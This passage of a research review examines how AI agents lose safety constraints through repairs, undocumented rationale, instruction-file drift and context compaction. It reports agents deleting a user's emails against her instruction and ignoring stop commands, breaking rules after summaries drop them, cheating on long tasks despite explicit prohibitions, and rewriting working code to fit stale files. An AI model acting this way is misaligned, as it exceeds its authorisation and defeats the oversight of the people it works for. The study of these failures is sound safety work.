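Asking for security reduced vulnerabilities but did not eliminate them. Shukla and colleagues counted 38 vulnerabilities under security-focused requests and 158 under requests for new features. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), which also used GPT-4o, found that security declined in 28.6 percent of editing sequences even with an explicit instruction to harden the code.

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026), the most detailed study of repeated repair, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, which, like GPT-4o, are now old models. Data collection started in December 2024. The models wrote configuration files for cloud services, a scanner checked the files, and the models received the errors and tried again, up to five times. In 13.8 percent of 5,968 runs, at least one security check that had passed in one version failed in the next. Under a stricter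 count, the figure was 3.3 percent.

The two figures differ because one check can apply to several parts of a configuration. If a file defines two storage areas and only one is encrypted, the encryption check both passes and fails. The looser count can record a regression even when this mixture stays the same from one version to the next. The stricter count requires the check to pass everywhere and then fail everywhere, so it does not count a regression when one of two encrypted areas loses its protection. The true rate probably lies between them. Many runs ended before any repair because the first version was already clean. Per repair step, the rates were 24.8 percent by the looser count and 5.2 percent by the stricter one.

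The steps that lost a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. This comparison, which the Mozilla study of human fixes lacked, supports the suspicion that large rewrites endanger safeguards. The model explicitly deleted a security setting in only 3.6 percent of the steps with a loss, or 8.2 percent under the strict count. Far more often, it added, removed or replaced whole blocks, and the new code lacked a protection that the old code had. Over a third of the failed checks passed again later in the same run.

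Newer models still introduce flaws while fixing others. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, repair their own Python programs. Depending on the model and the information it received, 15 to 22 percent of the repairs added at least one type of finding that the scanners had not reported before. But the total number of findings fell by 42 percent with one repair method and 57 percent with the other. The 15 to 22 percent figure counts new flaws rather than the return of old ones, and scanners raise some false alarms.

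Models can break behaviour that was correct even when the earlier requirements are still in the conversation, so forgetting does not explain every such loss. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) tested six models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on tasks that each consisted of eight requests in a single conversation. Depending on the model, between 40 and 73 percent of tasks lost behaviour that had previously been correct. In the 384 failures the researchers examined, the main cause was new code that conflicted with an earlier requirement. The only tested remedy that helped every model was rerunning the earlier tests after each change and returning to the last good version if any failed.

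### Months of maintenance

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to longer projects. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real Python repository and aims for a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits later. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent changes the code, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. Most of the 20 models avoided breaking any passing test in fewer than 25 percent of tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models released by early 2026, did so in more than 50 percent.

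This standard is demanding because a single broken test in 20 rounds counts as failure, even if the agent repairs it in the next round. The agent that changed the code was also forbidden to run any tests, a restriction most developers would find strange. Chen and colleagues compare the agents' code style with that of the human developers but don't report how often the humans caused regressions. The low rates therefore show that agents often break things when they work without tests, but not whether people would do better under the same rule. The rates also don't isolate security regressions, because the tests cover whatever each project happened to test.

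*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on programs that contain no human code. The agents build a program from scratch and then extend it through three to eight stages. At each new stage, an agent receives its existing code but not the earlier conversation, much as a coding agent does at the start of a session. To pass a stage, it must pass the new tests and every test from earlier stages, without seeing any of them. GPT 5.5, the best of the 15 models, passed 14.8 percent of the 196 stages, or 28.1 percent counting only the new tests.

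The gap between those two figures is not a regression rate, because an agent that never met a requirement in stage two fails the same test again in stage five without having broken anything. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) points out that results late in a sequence also combine the effects of task difficulty and the condition of the code the agent starts from.

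That condition got worse in 77 percent of the sequences, as a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. Telling the agents to write cleaner code improved their initial code but did not slow the decline. A safeguard is easier to overlook in the next rewrite when it is buried in a long, tangled function.

Newer models have improved on the pass rate only slightly. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, GPT-6 Astra passes 16.3 percent of the stages and Claude Opus 5.5 14.3 percent. GPT-6 Astra passes three more of the 196 stages than GPT 5.5.

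## Recording the reasons for a constraint

A development team also forgets the lesson of a fix as people change jobs, though more slowly than a coding agent does. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes how this happened in a large industrial software company. Decisions were kept in conversations, email and memory, so whoever took over a project had to reopen settled questions or guess the intent from the code. Designers record the reasons for a design, and the alternatives they rejected, less often than anything else they know about it.

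A decision record is a short dated document that states a design decision and the reasons for it. Michael Nygard coined the full name, architecture decision record, in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), though decision logs already existed (*Architecture Decision Record*, Martin Fowler's website). Nygard's format has a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the unwelcome ones. The team keeps each one- or two-page record in the same repository as the code. If the team later reverses the decision, it keeps the old record, marks it as superseded and links it to the new one.

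Nygard argued that a newcomer who doesn't know the reason for a decision can only blindly accept or change it. Either may turn out fine, but a blind change can destroy something valuable that no test covers, and a team that blindly accepts too many decisions becomes afraid to change anything. A developer working on the refund agent could make both mistakes, deleting the 200-dollar limit as clutter while preserving a workaround for a weakness that the current model no longer has.

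The early evidence for Nygard's format was slight. Cognitect had used it for about three months, and the six to ten developers who joined its projects in that time all liked the context the records gave them. Earlier templates were richer, with separate fields for assumptions. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) attributes the popularity of Nygard's format to how easy it is to adopt, but adds that it handles complicated decisions less well. The record of a safety constraint needs at least the field for assumptions, because a change elsewhere can make an assumption false without anyone touching the constraint.

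### A record for the refund limit

The shop's record might read as follows. It has Nygard's five parts and four more: assumptions, rejected alternatives, a test, and conditions for review and removal.

> **14. Employee approval above 200 dollars per order.** This record was accepted on 12 March and belongs to the payments team. Last year, fraudsters claimed that their laptops had arrived broken and persuaded the agent to refund up to 900 dollars per claim. Nearly all honest claims were below 200 dollars. We will therefore require an employee's approval before the agent pays a customer more than 200 dollars in total on one order, by any route. The refund tool enforces the limit, and the agent's instructions state it so that the agent can tell customers to expect a wait. We assume that every payment to a customer goes through the refund tool, that employees look at each claim before they approve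 it, and that most honest claims stay below 200 dollars. We rejected a limit per payment because five refunds of 190 dollars would come to 950, photographs of the damage because fraudsters can reuse or fake them, and approval for every refund because honest customers would wait days for small sums. Under this limit, customers with expensive claims wait up to a day, and employees have more requests to review and may start approving them without looking. After any change to the model, the instructions or the payment tools, we run 300 simulated conversations in which an insistent customer demands more than 200 dollars. We also run a code test that requests five refunds of 190 dollars on one order and checks that the tool refuses the second. We review the limit when we add any way of giving customers money or credit, when we change the model, or when more than one honest claim in twenty exceeds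 200 dollars. We remove it only if another control caps the loss per order and passes the same tests. Low fraud losses do not justify removing it, because the limit may be the reason they are low.

Like the safeguard that OpenSSH lost, the check in the refund tool needs a comment beside it, such as "Fraud limit. Read record 14 before changing." The developer who builds the voucher tool may never see that comment. The review conditions cover this case, but only if someone on the payments team hears about the new tool. The support agent should not have access to the record, so that no customer can extract it.

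### Experiments with students

In Falessi, Cantone and Becker's *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (2006), fifty master's students took over the design of a fictional hospital management system. The original designers had supposedly left, and the requirements had since changed. Each student reconsidered two earlier decisions. For one, they saw only what the designers had chosen. For the other, they also saw the goals behind the choice, how important each goal was, the alternatives, and a score for how well each alternative met each goal.

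Students made the right choice 86 percent of the time with the reasons and 64 percent without them, and took about as long either way. When teams of five discussed their decisions, 67 percent of the results were right with the reasons and 11 percent without, though these figures come from only nine teams.

Because the students always saw the decision, the difference must come from the extra information. This is better evidence for recording reasons than a comparison between a documented system and an undocumented one. But the extra information gave the students a lot of help. A student who knew the new requirements could adjust the scores and read off the answer, whereas a developer who reads "we added this after the laptop fraud" has much more to work out. The researchers also defined the right answer as the most popular one, which they say matched their own view of the most useful option.

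In an earlier experiment, which Falessi and colleagues summarise, participants tried to predict what a change would affect. Written reasons also helped them, but only part of the improvement was statistically significant. *The value of design rationale information* (Falessi, Briand and colleagues, 2013) reports two later experiments with 75 master's students, in which the value of a piece of information depended on its type and on the task. A record containing only the items that people needed at least half the time was about half as long as a full one. None of this work tested whether a safeguard survives when someone simplifies the system around it.

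In the 2006 experiment, a record took 17 minutes to write and three minutes to update after a change. That is little time to spend on a refund limit, but few projects spend even that. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, cite earlier research showing that decision records are rare in open-source software, where architecture documentation is informal and often depends on one person.

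AI agents may make it easier to record reasons. At a discussion that van Heesch and colleagues held with 22 practitioners and academics in July 2026, several participants said that drafting decision records was a common and uncontroversial use of AI. Some also used the records as memory between an agent's sessions. But an agent can supply a convincing reason that nobody had. Klatt and colleagues have their agent mark gaps instead of filling them, and require a person to approve every draft. Eleven of the 13 practitioners they interviewed would not accept unreviewed output, and one worried that polished drafts would tempt reviewers to skip the review.

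### How often instruction files give reasons

For many coding agents, the closest thing to a decision record is an instruction file. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars in October 2026 and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3 percent of them. Language models split the files into 341,852 statements and classified them. Of the statements that told an agent what to do, 74.0 percent gave no reason. Most projects (82.9 percent) gave a reason at least once, but only 10.8 percent ever cited an incident or other evidence.

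The 74 percent figure overstates the problem, because many instructions, such as which command runs a project's tests, can be followed safely without an explanation. The 10.8 percent figure is more relevant to a rule like the refund limit, which makes sense only in light of a past failure. But it doesn't show how many rules came from incidents that the files leave out. Both figures also rely on a model's classifications, only some of which a person checked.

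In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti used a stricter count and found that just 0.9 percent of instructions recorded the original reasoning behind them. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. "Use the cached build because it is faster" gives a reason, but it doesn't record the problem that led someone to write it.

### Why files grow

Blind acceptance seems to be the more common of Nygard's two errors in instruction files. The number of instructions in a file more than triples over its recorded history, and the median file ends up with 39. Chakrabarti attributes this to how hard it is to find out whether a line still matters. Suppose two of the shop's instructions each prevent large refunds. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless, but deleting both lets the fraud back in. A maintainer would have to test combinations of instructions to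 be sure which are unnecessary, and a file with 39 instructions has 2³⁹ combinations, or about 550 billion. A maintainer who knows why each line is there doesn't need to run these tests.

Chakrabarti turns this into a simple model:

chance of deletion at a given age ≈ chance that someone can still recover the reason × chance that the instruction is unnecessary

If the first factor shrinks by a constant proportion with every commit, maintainers will never delete some share of the instructions, and the file will keep growing for as long as people add to it. The model fitted to the data estimates that reasons have a half-life of 3.1 commits and implies that 74.5 percent of instructions are never individually deleted.

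The half-life is an inference, because the repositories record what people deleted but not what they remembered. Old instructions might survive because bad ones are deleted early, although Chakrabarti tested a version of that explanation and found that it fitted worse. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. That is consistent with their remembering the reasons, but they may also be more reluctant to delete a colleague's work. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a deployment in which the number of behavioural rules rose from 5 to 18 in three weeks and stayed at 18 in the fourth. One week is too short to show that the growth had stopped.

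Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, calls the liabilities that build up this way "prompt debt". They include prompts without owners or tests, and phrases whose purpose nobody remembers, such as a stray "IMPORTANT!!!". Developers admit to some of this debt in code comments, but Dingler argues that most of it stays hidden until something fails in production. One cause is that every test of a prompt means paying for calls to a model, while ordinary code tests cost almost nothing to rerun. If developers could test the effect of deleting a line for free, they would have less need to know why it was there.

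People also delete instructions blindly, mostly when they rewrite a whole file. Chakrabarti compared agents working from the old and new versions of such files in 11 projects. The rewrites had cut the average file from 111 instructions to 27. The agents met 42.1 percent of the projects' requirements with the old files and 37.5 percent with the new ones, so the rewrites had removed some lines that still mattered.

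### Testing the reason apart from the rule

Chakrabarti also ran an experiment that separates the effect of a reason from the effect of the rule it explains. It used a benchmark of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as using exactly four paragraphs, but hid those requirements. In each round, one model attempted the tasks with the current prompt, and a second model, the maintainer, saw some of the failures and revised the prompt. A new maintainer took over every round. In one version, maintainers could attach comments to each instruction recording the failure behind it, the suspected cause and what happened afterwards. The model doing the tasks never saw the comments.

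After 51 rounds, the prompts were 211.3 percent larger than the original instructions without comments, but only 1.4 percent larger with them. Both versions met 44.0 percent of the hidden requirements, compared with 85.6 percent for the original instructions, so the comments kept the prompts short but did not help the maintainers discover the requirements they were missing.

A shorter run of 15 rounds compared different kinds of comment, this time measuring excess size against the smallest set of instructions that worked.

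| What the maintainer had | Excess size of the prompt |
| --- | --- |
| No comments | 56.0% |
| Comments that it wrote but later maintainers could not read | 35.9% |
| Comments from unrelated tasks | −0.2% |
| Comments about its own instructions | 12.7% |

Maintainers given unrelated comments deleted the most, but the share of requirements their prompts met was 5.1 percentage points lower. Comments of any kind seem to encourage deletion, and only accurate ones help a maintainer choose the right lines to delete.

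This is the most direct evidence that reasons matter in their own right, but the setting differs from the refund agent's. A missing instruction about paragraphs causes a failure within a round or two, and the maintainer can put it back, whereas the shop could delete its limit and see no fraud for a year. Comments also misled the maintainer in 2.6 percent of the test cases, where it deleted a requirement it had already learned and ended up with an empty prompt. Chakrabarti warns that automatic deletion will sometimes remove instructions whose reasons still hold, and advises keeping a person involved and excluding safety-relevant instructions from automatic deletion altogether.

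### Ways to tie a rule to its reason

*Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes putting the reasons for a constraint in commit messages. Each message would contain labelled lines for constraints, rejected alternatives, warnings to future editors, and what the commit's author did and did not test. In the paper's example, a developer makes error handling deliberately broad because another service returns inconsistent codes, and warns others not to narrow it without checking that service. Before changing a file, an agent would run a command that collects these lines from the file's history.

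A commit message survives when someone deletes the code it describes, so a reason stored there could have helped OpenSSH's maintainers in their 2021 crash investigation. The message can still contain a reason that is false or has stopped being true. Stetsenko concedes that separate records work better for decisions that affect many parts of a system. The paper outlines a six-month comparison of two teams but reports no results.

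*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) compiles the rules in an instruction file into checks that run automatically. Some block forbidden commands before they execute, and others search the code for forbidden patterns or dependencies. On 300 programming tasks, 67.0 percent of an agent's final changes complied with every rule when the agent just had the file in its context. With the checks running, 88.3 percent did. When a second model reviewed the work and gave feedback instead, 50.3 percent did.

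The comparison somewhat favours ContextCov, because the checks that measured compliance had also told the agent what to correct. Sharma also generated the instruction files for the test from each project's existing documentation. When people examined a sample of the violations the checks reported in existing code, about one in six was a false alarm. Even so, a third of the changes broke a rule that the agent had been given, and knowing the rule's history would not necessarily have prevented that.

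ContextCov stores rules without their reasons, which makes ambiguous rules hard to interpret. It applies them strictly, so the rule "Use pnpm" (pnpm installs software packages) blocks three competing tools throughout the project. If the developer had noted that one folder depends on a pnpm feature, the check could have been narrower.

Castle and Rubeck's *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes a method that starts from individual failures. When a failure reveals a missing or mistaken policy, a person approves the correct outcome and the general rule that follows from it. The coding agent must then revise both the code and a written summary of the policy. An archive records who approved the change and why, and selected failures become regression tests. In the shop example, the failure would be a $900 refund for a laptop, and the rule would cover every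 payment on an order.

A small demonstration suggests that writing down the general rule is worth the effort. Programs built from the raw failures and programs rebuilt from the revised policy both handled all eight approved cases. On 21 new cases, the programs built from raw failures passed 14 and those rebuilt from the policy passed 17. The demonstration used one model and one order of cases, so a difference of three could easily be chance. It also tested only the benefit of stating a rule in general terms, not the benefit of recording who approved it and why.

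A language model could also compare each change with the decision records. Ghimire and Damian cite work by Su and colleagues showing that models detect violations well when the decision is visible in the code. The limit on payments would be visible there, but the assumption that employees look at claims before approving them would not.

These proposals would protect the shop in different ways.

| Proposal | Someone deletes the refund sentence | Someone adds a voucher tool |
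| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons in commit messages | The reason survives in the history for anyone who searches there | The new file has no history, so a search of it finds nothing |
| Rules compiled into checks | The next compilation has no sentence from which to build the check | A check on the refund tool misses vouchers |
| Failures tied to rules | The laptop test fails as soon as the agent pays again | The test fails only if it also counts vouchers |
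| A model that compares changes with decision records | It can flag the deletion if it has the record | It can flag the tool because the record covers payments "by any route" |

### When the written text is wrong

One objection to recording reasons is that the records also go out of date, and outdated text can do harm. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another, then had Claude Code and Codex add a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 percent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also changed working code to fit the outdated file, which broke the project's original tests 17 times.

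The researchers attribute this to how the text reaches the model. The model receives the instruction file as an instruction but the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that hidden text on a web page cannot take control of them. Adding one sentence that instructed the agent to follow existing code when it conflicts with the documentation raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2 to 91.4 percent.

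The instruction to trust the code over the documentation would be dangerous in the shop. If a developer had built the voucher tool without a limit, an agent extending it would find a rule in the documentation and no limit in the code, and would have been told to trust the code. The instruction works when the documentation is outdated, as it was in all 40 projects.

In real projects, a rule sometimes conflicts with the code because the code needs to change. Ghimire and Damian examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. At least 33 of them, or 18 percent, were already false when written, and in 26 of those cases all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. One file forbade a library that the project used in 107 places, so an agent that followed the existing code would add another use. Many of these rules described a goal, such as moving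 away from an old library, but most files didn't mention that.

(The study also compared commits made with and without visible help from an agent. Five of 1,728 agent-assisted commits broke a rule, against 9 of 5,752 others. With 14 cases in total, the data are compatible with no difference or with a large one, and the researchers estimate that they would need about 54,000 commits to tell.)

Some written claims stay accurate. When developers moved or deleted a folder that an instruction file mentioned, they corrected 61 percent of the outdated mentions, mostly in the same commit. The ones they missed at first tended to stay wrong. A person moving a folder can search for its name. But no file changes when honest refund claims begin to exceed 200 dollars, so nothing prompts anyone to update the recorded reason for a refund limit. That record therefore needs review conditions tied to events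 people will notice, and an owner who checks the sales figures.

A reason could also help an agent decide which side of a conflict to believe. Xu and Wu distinguish descriptions of the code, which an agent can check, from rules, which it should obey, and point out that both are often written as commands. "Use print for messages" may only describe an old habit. "Never pay more than 200 dollars without approval, because of last year's laptop fraud" is clearly a rule, and an agent that read it might add the missing limit to the voucher tool instead of leaving it out again. This remains untested, because Xu and Wu did not vary whether their files gave reasons, and in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* the model doing the tasks never saw the comments. In the PRECEPT experiments, agents' notes helped mainly with variants of the task they had just repaired, which suggests that the sentence about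 laptops might need to mention vouchers too.

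## How rules disappear from an agent's working context

During compaction, an agent can lose a rule that is still correct and that nobody deleted. For example, the shop's support agent could lose the refund limit if it reads the limit in a policy document and then spends hours on a complaint with dozens of messages, invoices and delivery records. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how most harnesses handle such a session.

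1. The context fills up. A model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and the harness usually steps in at 90 to 95 percent of that limit.
2. The harness asks a model, normally the one doing the work, to summarise the session so far.
3. The harness discards the old text. It starts a new context with the summary, an instruction to continue and the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions.
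4. When the new context fills up, the model writes another summary from the first summary and whatever has happened since.

In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Lost in Context Compaction*, 2026), models summarized 100,000 tokens in only about 350 to 860 tokens.

If the first summary leaves out the refund limit, the model writing the second summary doesn't receive it as input. An agent can reopen a file to check code that is no longer in its context. But when a rule is missing, nothing prompts the agent to look for it, so a saved copy of the whole conversation helps only if the agent happens to reread the right part. Salle and colleagues gave agents such a copy and told them where it was. The agents' task scores did not improve, though the study did not measure whether they recovered any rules.

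### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue wrote that the request had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction". Yue sent three messages from a phone telling the agent to stop, the last being "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued until Yue ran to the computer and shut it down.

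This explanation comes from a user, not from an investigation. Yue had earlier deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive, but she said in a later post, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, that one might have remained. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones. Afterwards, the agent wrote the approval rule into its memory file, which survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

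Wang and colleagues re-created the situation with 460 emails and an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens, produced 20 summaries, and continued from each one five times with a neutral message such as "Keep going." The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 continued sessions. In 28 of those 30, the instruction to wait was missing from the summary.

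Repeating the instruction right after the summary reduced the number to 13. In one of these sessions, the agent asked for confirmation and deleted emails in the same step. The summaries may have changed the task as well as dropping the rule. In the paper's example, a request for suggestions became an instruction to delete promotional emails and spam, so even an agent given the rule again would have had a conflicting goal.

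### Seven models and nine tasks

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect across seven models and nine tasks. In each session, the model received a rule, did some harmless work and then got a request that it could not fulfil without breaking the rule. In one task, the rule forbade sending email outside the company, and the later request was to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked whether the model's final action broke the rule.

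No model broke the rule it was given while the full conversation was in its context. After one compaction, models broke the rule in 30 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 0 percent for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Models never given the rule broke it in 47 percent of runs, so compaction removed nearly two-thirds of the rule's benefit.

The violation rate was 0 percent when the summary kept the rule and 38 percent when the summary dropped it. These figures also include runs in which planted text interfered with the summary. Summaries that omit a rule might be worse in other ways too, so Chen also tested the same summary with and without the rule. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when it was missing and in none when Chen put it back. This is good evidence that the missing rule caused the violations.

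Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. Its good record therefore came from better summaries rather than greater caution. Each pairing had only 15 runs, but the difference is large. A team that switches to a cheaper model just for the summaries could lose rules even if the agent's main model stays the same.

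Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points on average for five local policies, such as a 100-dollar limit on purchases, compared with 6 points for four norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. A model has no reason to refuse a 150-dollar purchase unless someone has told it about the limit. The shop's refund limit is also a local policy, so a safety test that covered only widely shared norms would miss its loss.

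The rule's location also mattered. In a smaller test with three models, violations did not increase when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. They rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. The refund limit, which the agent read in a document, belongs to the last group.

Every session ended with a request that conflicted with the rule, and Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, so the 30 percent figure is not an estimate of how often deployed agents break rules. When the summary length limit rose from 15 words to 300, the violation rate fell from 28 percent to 7 percent. Repeated compaction raised the rate to 78 percent after four rounds.

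### Prohibitions and feature requests

Salle and colleagues studied much longer jobs in October 2026. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program using only its documentation and a copy they could run. The first message contained three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no submission derived from the original or wrapped around it. The harness explicitly required summaries to keep constraints, but the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two.

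On average, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The GPT models also compacted more often, so they probably account for most of the later summaries. This change in the mix of models may explain part of the apparent growth in losses.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about as well with frequent compaction as with rare compaction, because they could reopen the files they had written. A team that monitored only task scores would not notice that the rules were gone.

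The researchers also examined 44 recorded sessions in which people worked with Claude Code. They used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated and to check whether the next summary preserved them. The summaries lost 19 percent of the constraints overall. They lost only 6.2 percent of requests for features, but 36.8 percent of limits on what the agent could change, such as "don't touch X", and 35.9 percent of instructions about how to work. A second model, which judged more strictly, put the overall loss at 24.5 percent and found broadly the same pattern.

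Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task. An agent building a website needs the requirement for a login page, and the half-finished page is also visible in the code. The agent can continue without the rule against changing the payment module.

### Why ConPACT finds so little kept

Wang and colleagues built a test suite, ConPACT, and found that only 17 percent of constraints survived. The table shows how much the published figures for a single compaction vary.

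| Study | Rules | What shortened the text | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | 269 constraints from users | Claude Code | 81% |
| Salle and colleagues, long tasks | Three rules against cheating | Three recent models | about 69% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Safety rules in 20 agent configurations | Claude Sonnet 4.6, halving the text | 53% |
| ConPACT, constraints from GitHub issues | 126 constraints | Small open models and two simpler methods | at most 29% |
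| ConPACT, inserted constraints | 15 constraints written for the test | The same, plus GPT-5.4-mini | 17% |

The way Wang and colleagues added the constraints partly explains the low figure. They inserted each one once, at the top of a long, unrelated history. One constraint, for example, told the agent to write every number as a word. The agent in that history had never received the instruction, so it never followed or repeated it, whereas agents working under real constraints sometimes do. The histories were also partly artificial, and those for the chat tests combined an average of 128 separate conversations.

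The model and method explain more of the variation in how often rules survive. The reported retention rates average about 50 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and 9 percent for the smaller open models. They are close to zero for two methods that write no summary, one of which keeps only the last five turns and so always discards a rule stated at the top of a long conversation. GPT-5.4-mini's results ranged from 6.7 percent on the combined chats to 98 percent on long research sessions, both with the same summary prompt, which included a heading for constraints and preferences.

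ConPACT's judge was also stricter, counting a constraint only if the summary stated it as an instruction, while Salle and colleagues also accepted constraints that a summary clearly implied. The 81 percent figure is therefore a better guide to current coding agents. The 17 percent figure shows how badly compaction can perform with weak models and a rule mentioned once, long before the compaction.

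Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, measured how many rules survived repeated rounds of compaction. Sonnet 4.6, using Claude Code's compaction prompt, kept 53 percent of safety rules after one round and 10 percent after five. Each round halved the text, leaving about 3 percent of the original length after five. The researchers also cut off any output that exceeded the length limit before scoring it, which may have removed rules that the model had kept. But their automatic check was lenient. Human reviewers of a sample found that 28 percent of the rules it had marked as preserved were weaker than the originals, often because the summary had dropped a qualifier. For example, "Check large refunds with an employee" would be a weakened version of the shop's limit.

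Even without compaction, a model may overlook a rule that is far back in a long conversation. Wang and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on six constraints, with the model writing its own replies and tool calls. It complied in 73.4 percent of cases when the constraint was at the top of the full history, 31.8 percent after compaction, and 99.7 percent when the constraint was repeated after the summary. Without the constraint, it happened to comply in 27.8 percent of cases.

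None of these experiments tested whether a rule survives more often when its reason is attached. The closest evidence comes from adding "This is an important constraint" before the rule. With the better of two prompts, this raised the share of rules that gpt-oss-120b kept in the tool-use sessions from 24.4 to 38.3 percent. Explaining the laptop fraud might likewise make the refund limit seem important, but it would also give the model more text to shorten.

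### Whether agents break the rules they lose

The evidence that summaries drop rules is stronger than the evidence that this causes harm in ordinary work. Salle and colleagues found that in 10 of the 12 long-task runs where Claude Opus 4.6 committed violations, it started cheating before any summary could have dropped a rule. In those 10 runs, the cheating typically began within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. They also suggest that breaking a rule could lead an agent to leave it out of summaries, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it.

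The GPT models, by contrast, broke a rule before the first compaction in only one of their 21 runs with violations. In 15 of those runs, they first broke a rule after a summary had dropped it. But these models dropped most rules at almost every compaction, so a violation would often have followed such a summary even if losing the rule had no effect.

The researchers therefore compared rules that summaries dropped with rules they kept, leaving out runs in which an agent had broken a rule before the first compaction. Agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 0.6 percent of cases and a kept rule in 0.3 percent. In the real coding sessions, they broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again and 26 of the 137 preserved ones. Both differences suggest that compaction does harm, but either could easily be due to chance.

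These low rates are compatible with Chen's much higher ones, because half of the dropped constraints in the real sessions never became relevant again. The shop's agent could lose the refund limit repeatedly without consequence if no customer asked for more than 200 dollars. A fraudster who asks for more than that in every conversation creates conditions much closer to Chen's test.

### Pinning

Pinning means keeping rules in a separate list that compaction can't alter and copying them back into the context after each summary. In Chen's experiment, pinning brought violations back to zero for all seven models. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token conversation. Pinning didn't make the models overcautious either. In a test, three of them carried out 99 percent of permitted requests when the rule was pinned and 90 percent when it was only in its original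 place.

Chen's harness was given the rules to pin, but in ordinary use a system must first identify them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting constraint to a list, which captured 90 to 95 percent of the inserted constraints. Processing a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds. But the model read only the user's messages, so it would miss a refund limit in a policy document. The method also has no step for removing outdated rules. If a manager raised the limit to 300 dollars during the conversation, the list could contain both the old and new limits.

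*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends collecting constraints from the user's messages before the agent reads untrusted material. Collecting them from documents too would find more constraints, but anyone who wrote a web page or email that the agent read could then add to the list. Each time the agent's history is compacted into a summary, a model would check that the summary still contains every constraint, and the harness would block or repair the summary if one was missing. This check adds a model call to each compaction.

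Zerhoudi and colleagues instead sort every line of the agent's stored text by type and pin the safety rules and procedures. Over five rounds, their system kept 96 percent of the rules that its classifier had recognised. Rules phrased as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", are harder to recognise. GPT-5.4-mini identified every rule in a test set when the rules were worded as commands, but only 62 percent when the same rules were worded as facts. Asking whether removing a line could make some action unsafe raised that to 90 percent. The shop would have this problem if its policy document read "Maria's team handles refunds above 200 dollars."

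Pinned rules also leave less space for everything else. When the researchers halved the text, their system kept about half of the background facts, whereas cutting off the end of the text kept three-quarters. If the rules and procedures alone don't fit in the available space, the system reports that it cannot compact safely.

A pinned rule is still only text that the model may disobey, as the 13 inbox sessions with a repeated instruction show. Yue's agent had no check like the one in the shop's refund tool. If the email tool itself had required Yue's confirmation, the agent could not have deleted anything without it, even after losing the instruction.

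## How automatic optimisation removes overlapping safeguards

Compaction drops rules as a side effect of shortening text. An automatic optimiser can delete a rule because the agent scores better without it. Some systems let an agent, or another model working on it, rewrite the agent's harness in a loop. PRECEPT revised its library of security principles in this way. A typical loop has four steps:

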